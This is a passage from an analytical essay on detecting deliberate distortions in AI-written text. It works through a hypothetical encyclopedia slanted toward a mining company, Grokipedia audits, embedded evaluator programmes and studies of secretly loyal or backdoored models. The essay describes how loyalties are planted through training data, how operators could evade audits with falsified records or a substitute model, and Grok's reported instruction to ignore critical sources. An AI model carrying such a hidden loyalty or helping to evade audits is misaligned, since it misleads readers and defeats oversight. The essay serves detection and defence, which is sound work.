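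The log also now listed as rejected many suggestions that Grok had once accepted. DiResta and Robertson trace this to an apparent rewrite of the whole encyclopedia on 14 March, after which the software could no longer find the passages that the suggestions referred to. For example, Grok had approved ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, but nine now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

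This looks like a software fault, not an attempt to hide anything, but anyone relying on the live log would still have got a false history. The researchers could tell only because the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved the earlier decisions from a public feed of edits, and that feed stopped working between mid-January and early March.

Updates resumed in the autumn. Monakhova reported on 30 September 2026, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, that Grok had already reviewed the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Felapton (2026) noticed that people who had died since April were now listed as dead, but less prominent pages still had many errors. A burst of updates after five months would help an operator hide changes to 200 articles, because the timing of those changes would no longer stand out.

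### Signed records of data and models

Auditors can save copies of a log in case it changes, but they can't save what they never see, such as training data. Cryptographic hashing partly solves this problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. An operator can publish the hash of its training data without revealing the data. If it also signs the hash with a secret key, anyone can verify that the hash came from the operator.

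The operator can chain its records together so that it can't quietly rewrite an old one. If rₖ is the k-th record, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, then

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ rₖ).

Each hash depends on its own record and all earlier ones. Suppose a newspaper saves h₁₀₀. If the operator later alters the fifth record, every hash from h₅ onwards changes, so h₁₀₀ no longer matches the newspaper's copy.

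For the mining articles, the useful records would be the training data, the model version, the prompt, the documents the model retrieved and the text it produced. An assessor with access to them might find that somebody had added 3,000 of the company's documents to the training data just before the slant appeared. If the model's text gives 4,000 cubic metres and the published article gives 400, somebody changed the figure after the model produced it.

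The assessor could even generate the articles again from the recorded model, prompts and documents, and compare them with the published versions. This need not be expensive, since Saeed and Razniewski spent little to generate a whole encyclopedia. It would produce fewer false alarms than a comparison with Wikipedia, because the model would repeat many of its ordinary errors. The assessor would have to compare claims rather than sentences, because the wording would vary between runs. But if the distortion is in the model itself, the new articles will contain it too.

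A signature shows that a record has not changed since the operator signed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. For example, an operator could sign a list of training documents that leaves out the company's 3,000.

Current practice falls far short of such records. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. The company had said only that the data for o3 and o4-mini included publicly available information, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. That description would be true whether or not the data included thousands of documents from a mining company.

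### Who can approve a change

Separation of duties, under which nobody can both make a change and approve it, is meant to prevent distortions that records would only help investigate afterward. According to xAI, one employee acting without approval caused the February episode, and the May change got around the company's review process. Enforcing separation of duties in software might have prevented both.

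Suppose one employee in fifty would be willing to favour the mining company. If one of them needs a colleague's approval and the system picks the colleague at random, there is a 2% chance of getting someone equally willing. With two reviewers, the chance is 0.02², or 0.04%. A reviewer who isn't willing must still notice what the change does, which is easy if the change is a line about the dam but much harder if it is thousands of training documents. The names of everyone who approved the change would also give investigators somewhere to start.

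The calculation doesn't hold if the order comes from the chief executive, because employees who would refuse a colleague may obey. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is especially concerned about the leaders of AI companies because they have direct access to the systems that train the models and can bypass security and monitoring requirements.

### Assessors inside the companies

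An outsider who works inside the company can ask about things missing from the records. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. At the encyclopedia, such a person could ask who wanted the line about the dam and check whether the published prompt matches the one on the company's servers. The auditing game by Marks and colleagues suggests that access matters, since only the teams with the training data found what the researchers had hidden.

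Anthropic has given this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team of six works in Anthropic's offices, and the company can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

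METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that might help other developers. That is a plausible reason for keeping research methods secret, but a company could equally call its contract with a mining firm confidential.

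OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication. Two of the groups have described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research did so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce, a research nonprofit, did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

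| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
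| Other limits on publishing | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor can disclose | How redactions or a refusal to confirm affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

These terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards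 yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. At the encyclopedia, a rule like Apollo's would be a serious weakness, because an employee with a guilty conscience may be the only person willing to reveal an arrangement with the mining company.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The last objection seems the most serious, since it applies to any assessor a company invites in. Some assessment terms limit the company's control. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People would also notice if the company ended an assessment early, though they might not learn why.

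The assessments are also limited because Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that produces a distortion on an operator's orders is doing what its developer intended, and could easily pass.

### Whether defenders have the advantage

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is more optimistic about finding hidden loyalties. It argues that defenders have something definite to look for, because such a loyalty serves a specific person or group. Banerjee develops the idea by comparing secret loyalties with misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful aims that nobody intended, and gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against.

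Several of the reasons depend on the fact that somebody has to plant a loyalty. That person will probably use an AI system for the technical work and must tell it what to do in fairly plain language, so the company can search its chat logs for the request. Catching the culprit also stops them from trying again, whereas misalignment may reappear the next time the company trains a model. Defenders may also be able to carry out the attack themselves and learn what traces it leaves, although Banerjee calls this a weak claim.

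The other reasons concern whom the loyalty serves. A single attacker is unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so models from different companies can check one another. The list of likely beneficiaries is also short, with perhaps 25 high-priority names, plus another 500 to 2,000 if it includes all the technical insiders at the leading AI companies.

Some of this applies to the encyclopedia. A request to favour the mine may well be in somebody's chat log, and a rival's model would probably still give 4,000 cubic metres, unless it had learned from web pages that the mining company planted. The short list is less useful, because Banerjee is worried about coups and other seizures of power, so it consists of government officials and people at AI companies. A mining company would not be on it, and far more people and firms might want a favourable encyclopedia article.

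The problem is easier than misalignment but still not easy, as Banerjee says. Banerjee is not confident that the leading companies have the necessary logging and monitoring.

The more basic objection is that these advantages belong to whoever controls the records. If a rogue employee or a foreign government has planted the loyalty, the company still controls its logs and has good reason to search them. But if the company itself ordered the distortion, it can delete the chat, publish a harmless prompt and show the assessors a different model. Similarly, the ICML paper accepts that public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company admits to, but argues that secret ones need technical solutions because they are designed to evade scrutiny.

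Supporters of openness can reply that falsifying a record is riskier than keeping none. A false record has to agree with everything else that outsiders can check, including the model's answers, copies that others have saved and articles that an assessor regenerates. Somebody has to write it, which adds to the number of people who might talk, and a court or regulator can punish a specific false statement more easily than silence. This is a good argument about a large company with many employees and curious outsiders, but it is weaker for an encyclopedia that one owner runs with a handful of staff.

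Inspecting the production process also assumes that its records are available. An operator who plans to distort the mining articles can decline to publish its prompts and training data unless a law or an important customer requires them. Declining will not attract much suspicion, because many honest companies keep theirs secret for commercial reasons.

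## Can a deliberate distortion be told from ordinary error or open slant?

When an operator doesn't share its records, the auditor has to judge from the errors in the published text, and most of those are accidents. Suppose an automatic checker catches 90% of the altered mining articles and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It flags 180 of the 200 altered articles and 9,998 of the 999,800 unaltered ones, so only 1.8% of its flags are correct. A newspaper that picked one flagged article and accused the operator of tampering with it would almost certainly be wrong.

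Bayes' rule gives the general result. If T is the share of altered articles that the checker catches, F is its false alarm rate and p is the altered share of all articles, then

share of flags that are real = T·p / [T·p + F·(1 − p)].

With p at 0.0002, false alarms far outnumber the real cases unless F is tiny. For half the flags to be real, F would have to fall to about 0.00018, or one false alarm per 5,600 honest articles.

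A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were unrelated, it would confirm 162 real cases and 100 false ones, so 62% of the remaining flags would be real. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so the systems missed partly different errors. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions, as is the court's missing finding about the crack in the dam.

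### A test with planted manipulation

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured how well language models detect hidden intentions, their term for covert agendas in a model's answers that steer its users. They defined ten types, including commercial manipulation, political manipulation and disinformation. To know in advance which answers should be manipulative, they instructed two small models to manipulate only when a question touched on a chosen topic, much as an operator might do for the mine. Half of the 4,000 test questions touched on such a topic. Other models then judged the answers, given either the specific type of manipulation to look for or only a general description of manipulation.

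The last column of the table applies the measured error rates to the invented encyclopedia.

| Judge | Knew the type? | Manipulated answers missed | Honest answers flagged | Real cases among flags in the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 12% | 10% | 0.18% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 20% | 19% | 0.08% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27% | 10% | 0.15% |
| o3 | No | 52% | 3% | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 2% | 66% | 0.03% |

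Srivastav and colleagues also gave the judges all ten definitions at once. GPT-4.1 then missed only 9% of the manipulated answers but flagged 29% of the honest ones, so the lack of definitions was only part of the problem.

The test was easy in one respect, because each manipulation was overt and contained in a single answer. Some flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, since a judge could notice a manipulation other than the planted one. Stronger models than GPT-5.4 have appeared since, but GPT-5.4 did not clearly improve on GPT-4.1. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. Its false alarm rate would have to fall almost 700-fold before half of its flags in the encyclopedia were correct.

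Even a perfect judge would not settle whether a distortion was deliberate. Srivastav and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can come from deliberate tampering or from training that had an unintended effect, as when a model rewarded for answers that users like learns to flatter them.

### How often honest AI text is wrong

To judge whether the mining articles contain too many errors, the auditor needs to know how many an honest system would make. Published error rates vary widely with the method. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied AI Overviews, the AI answers Google shows above its search results. They submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against physicians' criteria. Where the criteria included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the answers passed that check. Where physicians had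 named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the answers contained one. An earlier analysis of 4,326 searches, described in The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, put the share of wrong answers at 9%. Google said that analysis had "serious holes".

The normal error rate for one product could therefore be 7%, 9% or 22%, depending on the questions and the grading. An auditor who finds errors in 8% of the claims about the mine can't tell from these figures whether 8% is high.

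Ordinary errors can also look planted. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that Google's answers lost, so an omission is not suspicious in itself. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an AI checker had accepted and found five wrong, though none was an outright invention. One answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another answer repeated the mistake. An auditor might suspect a careful manipulator when a slightly wrong figure appears twice, but nobody had planted this one.

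Ordinary errors also cluster. Adair, a journalism professor, counted 32 in Grokipedia's article about Adair's own career. A separate article merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name, adding 19 years in the minor leagues. It is hard to think of anyone who would benefit from these errors, although so many on one subject might look like a deliberate campaign.

### Comparing the mine with other mines

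Matched controls, such as disputes over other mines, give the auditor a better baseline than a published error rate. The controls should resemble the dam dispute in whatever affects accuracy, such as how obscure the subject is, how many sources cover it and how recent the events are. The same checker then examines the claims about the dam and the controls.

Suppose it finds 32 errors in 400 claims about the dam and 16 errors in 400 claims about the control topics. The error rates are 8% and 4%, or 6% for the two together. If the true rates were equal, the standard error of the difference would be

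√[0.06 × 0.94 × (1/400 + 1/400)] ≈ 0.0168.

The observed difference of 0.04 is 2.4 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least this size, in either direction, about 1.7% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.017. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

However, an auditor who had no reason to single out the mine would have run the same comparison on many topics. If none of 50 topics was deliberately distorted, the chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.017 or lower is 1 − 0.983^50, or 58%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 topics, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and the result for the mine is no longer significant.

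Saeed and Razniewski used both control topics and this correction when they compared the wording of models writing in different political roles. They made 648 comparisons of vocabulary on three historical subjects, and 37 differences remained significant after the correction. On the control topics, quantum physics and the Japanese comic *One Piece*, only six did. Including these topics let the researchers check whether the roles changed the wording everywhere or mainly on subjects with political content.

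### Which way the errors point

The count of errors ignores whom they help. Suppose that 27 of the 32 errors about the dam favour the company. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt it, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

2 × [C(32,27) + C(32,28) + … + C(32,32)] / 2³² ≈ 0.0001,

where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 32. This passes the threshold of 0.001 even though the difference in frequency did not. Direction can tell the auditor more than frequency because an honest model may well make extra mistakes about a remote valley, but has less reason to make nearly all of them in the company's favour.

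The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that ordinary errors split evenly, which they may not do if the sources are one-sided. The auditor can test this on the control topics, but the 16 errors found there are too few. Even if eight of them favoured the mining companies, comparing 27 out of 32 with 8 out of 16 gives a p-value of about 0.02. The auditor would have to check about 5,000 control claims to find 200 errors. If those split evenly, the p-value would fall below 0.001.

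The other assumption is that the errors are separate mistakes. A model that has misread one press release may repeat the mistake in a dozen articles, as with the heart-rate threshold. If the 32 errors came from only eight misunderstandings, and seven of these helped the company, the p-value would be 2 × 9/256, or 0.07. The auditor should therefore group errors with a common origin before counting them. Grouping weakens the test when the operator has planted the same false figure everywhere, because all the copies then count as a single mistake.

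### Politicians on Grokipedia

Posztos and Philipp Koch ran a real test of this kind, with Wikipedia as the baseline. They split the biographies of 1,614 politicians into sentences and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two probabilities across its sentences, and its shift is its lean on Grokipedia minus its lean on Wikipedia.

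Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report, for example, that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia's sentence begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier assigned a probability close to 1 that the author of Grokipedia's sentence was conservative, and close to 0 for Wikipedia's.

In February 2026, when the sample was smaller, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia, with an average shift of 0.126. The average shift was 0.001 for the 590 Democrats and 0.002 for all 98,013 people whose biographies the researchers could match, most of whom were not American politicians. From these figures alone, a reader would conclude that Grokipedia favours Republicans.

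The politicians' own ideology explains the pattern better. Of the 1,614 politicians in the November sample, 1,022 had a score based on their votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. A biography's lean rose with this score by 0.437 per unit on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia. The shift is roughly

0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score.

The two terms cancel for a Democrat with a score of −0.3 and add up to 0.135 for a Republican with a score of 0.3. More liberal Democrats shift to the left, which is why the party's average is close to zero. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. The constant of 0.067 complicates this conclusion a little, because a politician in the exact centre also shifts to the right.

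They then tested whether the shift was larger for Republicans backed by Musk. His America PAC had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans. The control group was 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where the PAC had spent nothing. The average shift was 0.172 for the supported group and 0.156 for the control group, a difference of 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072). Grokipedia had also not edited the supported Republicans' biographies more often during the campaign.

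This weakens the hypothesis that Grokipedia slants biographies to help the candidates whom Musk's money supported. An average extra shift of more than 0.072, half the shift other Republicans received, is unlikely. A smaller average shift is still possible, as is a large shift in very few biographies. If one of the 27 biographies had an extra shift of 0.5, the group's average would rise by only 0.019. The test also does not cover Musk's companies or critics.

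The cause of the broader slant is also unknown. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, but they could not tell whether other language models would do the same. If other models would, the slant could have arisen without anyone at xAI choosing it.

What the classifier measures is also somewhat uncertain, because it cannot distinguish taking a side from describing one. Wikipedia's lean also rises with ideology, and Koch and Posztos think this suggests that the classifier reacts to the positions a biography describes. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found signs that models without special training mistake superficial features of election coverage for ideology. But a simple count of phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress gave a result similar to the classifier's. These phrases were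 more common in Grokipedia's Republican biographies than in Wikipedia's, while the Democratic biographies showed no significant difference.

A July 2026 audit by Vlahos and colleagues used a different method, comparing 1,394 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about government members from 145 countries. Each politician was scored on nine scales, using experts' ratings of the politician's party, and four AI judges rated how favourable each article was to its subject. All four judges' ratings showed more bias on Grokipedia, including those from Grok, which wrote it. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's showed no such tendency. Politicians from parties more supportive of LGBT equality tended to have less favourable articles on Grokipedia and more favourable ones on Wikipedia. The nine scales explained 22% of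 the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's articles, against 6% for Wikipedia's.

Both audits found that a politician's views affect the biography more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but their findings are harder to reconcile on the reason. If Grok wrote about all politicians as their supporters would, socially liberal ones should also come out well, but the July audit found the opposite. The findings may not conflict, because the audits covered different countries and addressed different questions, and a biography can sound liberal yet portray a liberal politician unfavorably. Vlahos and colleagues also leave open whether the slant comes from Grok's training data or its instructions.

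Neither result is evidence of a hidden, narrow distortion, because xAI was open about wanting a different outlook from Wikipedia's and the slant is broad enough for outsiders to measure.

### When the judge is biased

The July audit also shows how much a result can depend on the judge. Claude rated 25% of the articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% as neutral. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, although they were within one point of each other on 88%. The share of articles rated biased therefore means little on its own. The difference between the encyclopedias is better evidence because every judge found it, though its size ranged from 0.04 points for Grok to 0.24 for Claude.

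Grok's small gap might suggest that it went easy on its own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of favouritism. Ten models chose story elements from a fixed list and then rated one another's choices, so that writing style could not reveal who had chosen what. Without labels, the models did not favour their own choices once the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. With labels, judges scored a selection 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

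In the July audit, the judges saw the article and the politician's name but not the encyclopedia's name, so that name cannot explain Grok's small gap. Grok might still have recognised its own style, though.

Famous names can also sway a judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a model rate business plans with an added sentence naming a backer. Ratings were about 13 percentage points higher when the backer was Elon Musk than when it was an unknown person. For the mining articles, the auditor can replace the names of the company, the villages and the encyclopedia with invented ones before a judge sees the text. The judge should also not know which articles are controls.

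Hiding names won't remove every bias, so people need to check a sample of the judge's decisions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average political ratings of three AI judges with those of three people on 100 answers. The correlation was 0.626, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was a hard test, because the researchers had picked the kind of answer on which the AI judges disagreed most. Still, the agreement is too weak to support a serious accusation based on a single article. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare their judges with people.

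The check has to measure each type of error separately. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends this instead of relying on average accuracy. In the direction test, for example, suppose the mining articles contain 200 true claims that help the company and 200 that hurt it. If the judge wrongly rejects 6% of the first group and 2% of the second, it will report 12 errors in the company's favour and four against. Its overall false alarm rate of 4% looks respectable, but the one-sided pattern comes entirely from the judge's own mistakes.

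Once people have measured a judge's mistakes, the auditor can correct for them. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether the pages that Google's answers cited supported their statements, and it approved 47.1%. People then reviewed 100 of its decisions. They considered 67 statements supported, of which the classifier had approved 51, and 33 unsupported, of which it had approved three. If x is the true share of supported statements, then

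0.471 = (51/67)·x + (3/33)·(1 − x),

which gives x ≈ 0.567. Because the human sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%.

Rare labels need extra care. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 33 claims their AI judge had labeled supported, 33 it had labeled refuted and 33 it could not settle. The person labeled only 24 of the 99 refuted, so at least nine of the judge's 33 refutations were mistaken. An auditor looking for planted falsehoods relies on that label, so someone should read every refuted claim about the mine and an equal number from the control topics before publishing.

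### Wrong, one-sided or intended

An auditor needs different evidence to conclude that a text is wrong, that its errors favour one party, or that someone intended them. To show that the text is wrong, the auditor needs reliable sources and a person to confirm the error. A low similarity score between the new article and another article is not enough, because the new one may be better. A proven error justifies asking for a correction, whatever caused it.

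To show that the errors favour the company, the auditor also needs to record whether each error helps or hurts the company, compare the results with control topics, and use a judge that people have checked. A newspaper could then fairly report that the encyclopedia misleads its readers in the company's favour.

A p-value of 0.0001 makes evenly split errors an unlikely explanation, but one-sided sources could produce the same pattern as a deliberate distortion. The p-value is therefore not enough to report that the operator intended the distortion, and it does not mean that there is one chance in 10,000 that the operator is innocent.

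| Explanation | Probability before the audit | Chance of producing the pattern | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate distortion | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| One-sided sources | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Evenly split errors | 0.949 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Dividing the product for deliberate distortion by the sum of all three products gives a probability of about 2%. Suppose that companies dominate the sources on the control disputes just as heavily, but the articles about those disputes show no slant. One-sided sources then become a poor explanation for the slant about the dam. If the chance that such sources would produce it falls from 0.8 to 0.01, the probability of a deliberate distortion rises to 57%. Good controls can turn a remote possibility into a serious suspicion, but 57% is far from proof. Even a deliberate distortion may be the mining company's work rather than the operator's.

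Proof of intent usually has to come from evidence of how someone produced the text. The instruction for Grok 3 to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump is strong evidence because a person had to write it. Ruwiki's changes followed a clear pattern, but researchers could be confident about their purpose because Ruwiki's founder had described it openly. For the mine, similar evidence might be a line in the system prompt, a request in an employee's chat log or a contract with the company.

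An outsider without access to any of these can still test how the operator handles corrections by submitting 20 well-documented corrections that would hurt the company, 20 that would help it, and similar ones on the control topics. An operator who rejects the ones that would hurt the company but accepts nearly all the others at least knows about those errors and has chosen to keep them. A failure to respond is much weaker evidence, because the operator may have stopped reviewing corrections on every subject, as Grokipedia did in April.

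## Must the auditor already know which topic to check?

An auditor can compare the mine with other mines, or submit corrections about it, only after thinking of the mine. Suppose that the encyclopedia has 5,000 articles on mining and that all 200 altered ones are among them. An auditor who knows only that the distortion concerns mining can sample from those 5,000, where the altered share p is 0.04 instead of 0.0002. For a 95% chance of meeting an altered article, the auditor needs

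n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.96 ≈ 73.4,

or 74 articles, against about 15,000 from the encyclopedia as a whole. If reviewers recognise only three in ten altered articles, p falls to 0.012 and the number rises to 249, which is still a manageable amount of reading.

A suspicion helps even if the auditor can't narrow it to one topic. Checking 20 suspected topics of 5,000 articles each takes 20 × 74 = 1,480 articles, a tenth of what random sampling needs. The advantage disappears only when the list reaches about 200 topics, because it then covers the whole encyclopedia.

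An auditor with a finished text and a good reference may not need to suspect a topic in advance, because counting refuted claims by narrow subject could make the mining articles stand out. But an auditor can check a chatbot's answer about the dam only after someone has asked for it.

### An audit at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger measured how much prior knowledge helps, using their models that secretly favoured one politician. The loyalty appeared only with users whose extreme views would help that politician if acted on. They questioned each model in five ways, such as asking it outright whom it served. For each way, they ran ten hand-written prompts three times, giving 30 replies per model. The table totals the replies from three models of different sizes.

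| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty, out of 450 |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0 |
| The politician, but not the condition | 21 |
| Both | 52 |

When the auditor knew only the politician, the most successful combination of model and method revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 replies (17%). Knowing only the condition didn't help, so the politician's name seems to be the more useful clue. However, the replies all came from a small set of prompts, and a score of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

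The same questions revealed no loyalty in ordinary versions of the models. Lamerton and Roger could be sure of this because they read every reply that an AI judge had flagged. Across all the models, 35 of the judge's 106 flags were wrong.

They also had an AI agent hold 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. Separate AI judges then scored the conversations for signs of trouble. The scores separated loyal models from ordinary ones only when the agent knew both the politician and the condition, and even then not consistently. People who read the conversations from that level found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of them, depending on the model. But the smallest ordinary model produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, so the behaviour alone was weak evidence of loyalty. Swapping in other politicians' names gave clearer evidence. For the middle-sized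 model, the real beneficiary stood apart from four alternatives on three of the four scores.

Screening the training data worked better and did not require knowing which politician was involved. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each of several data sets and rated how concerning they were. In one set, it gave seven conversations the top rating, and five of these were planted. As planted conversations became rarer, the figures fell to three out of five and then one out of three. Nine of the 15 flags were therefore correct, but with so few flags, the true share could probably be anywhere between 36% and 80%. One correct flag may be enough to start an investigation. However, the planted conversations encouraged extreme acts, which a monitor can easily recognise as concerning, and it would have much less reason to flag a mining company's press release.

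Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples were small and that more sophisticated attacks might evade the screening. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in the agent's conversations than in their own tests, which may partly explain why the agent found so little. They tried no white-box methods, and conclude that black-box audits probably need to be combined with white-box audits and data screening. A slant about the dam might be easier to bring out than this loyalty, because an ordinary question about the dispute could be enough, but the auditor would still have to think of asking it.

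### The cost of trying every combination

An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary can try one candidate after another. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary under each possible condition and comparing how often the behaviour appears. With B beneficiaries, C conditions and r conversations for each pair, the search takes

N = B × C × r

conversations. For the encyclopedia C is 1, because every reader sees the same article. A chatbot built on the same model might favour the mine only when the user seems to be an investor, or only in the language that the villagers speak.

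Testing 500 companies and public figures under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations per pair (about the number Lamerton and Roger used), would take 1,000,000 conversations. At ten cents each to run and judge, they would cost $100,000.

The auditor must also avoid false alarms among 50,000 pairs. Suppose the model's answer looks favourable 50% of the time for the real pair and 5% of the time for any other. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor must require at least nine favourable answers out of 20 before flagging a pair. The real pair would meet that threshold 75% of the time.

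Searching in two rounds is much cheaper. The auditor first holds five conversations per pair, or 250,000 in total, and keeps every pair with at least two favourable answers. About 1,130 other pairs will remain by chance, and the real pair will remain 81% of the time. Holding another 20 conversations for each remaining pair brings the total to roughly 273,000. Because so few pairs are left, a threshold of seven favourable answers out of 20 gives the same protection against false alarms. The real pair passes both rounds 77% of the time, so the auditor does slightly better, and the search costs about $27,000.

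This saving depends on the wide gap between 5% and 50%. If the model writes "agitators" only somewhat more often about this roadblock than about others, the auditor may need 160 accounts per pair, or 8 million in all, before correcting for the number of pairs tested. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical even for a moderately broad set of candidates, and recommend starting with the most plausible threats.

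### Drawing up a list of suspects

The auditor could start with the operator's own interests. For the encyclopedia, the auditor could list its owners, investors, advertisers and large customers, the lawsuits it faces, and the governments that could restrict its business. If the owner holds shares in the mining company, the auditor would know to check the dam dispute before reading any articles about it.

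There is some evidence that such lists of interests help auditors choose the right topics. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 50 questions on subjects sensitive for Meta to eight AI systems. The answers from Meta's own chatbot clearly differed from the others, but those from Llama 4, the openly available model on which Meta built the chatbot, did not. The lists can also produce false leads. Posztos, for example, looked for extra favouritism towards Republicans whom Musk's money had supported and found none.

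Readership can help an auditor decide which articles to check first. The articles that Ruwiki changed were widely read on the Russian Wikipedia, so an auditor who chose pages in proportion to their views would have picked one about eight times as often as an auditor who chose at random. If the altered mining articles attracted 0.1% of the encyclopedia's views, the auditor would need about 3,000 draws, compared with 15,000 when choosing at random. If they attracted only 0.002%, the auditor would need 150,000. Weighting by readership makes an audit better at finding distortions that reach many people but worse at finding obscure ones, which may still matter a great deal to a judge hearing the villagers' case.

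An auditor can also give priority to controversial subjects. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, needed a broad list of political figures and gave each candidate a popularity score,

score = ln L + ln v − ln c,

where L is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person, v is the number of page views outside the English edition, and c measures how unevenly those views are spread over time. They included all social activists, political scientists and diplomats who met some basic criteria, such as having a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official UN languages. Politicians and soldiers needed a score of 13, while businesspeople and journalists needed 15. Suppose that the mine's chief executive has articles in ten languages, 200,000 views and a c of 1. The score is 2.3 + 12.2 − 0 = 14.5, so the executive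 narrowly misses the list, although a politician with the same figures would be on it.

Late in 2024, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe each of 3,991 people in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. They did not have to specify in advance whom the models might favour. When they compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, the people the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. A broad search can therefore reveal whom a group of models favours, at least when the favouritism extends to dozens of well-known people.

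### Putting the same questions to several models

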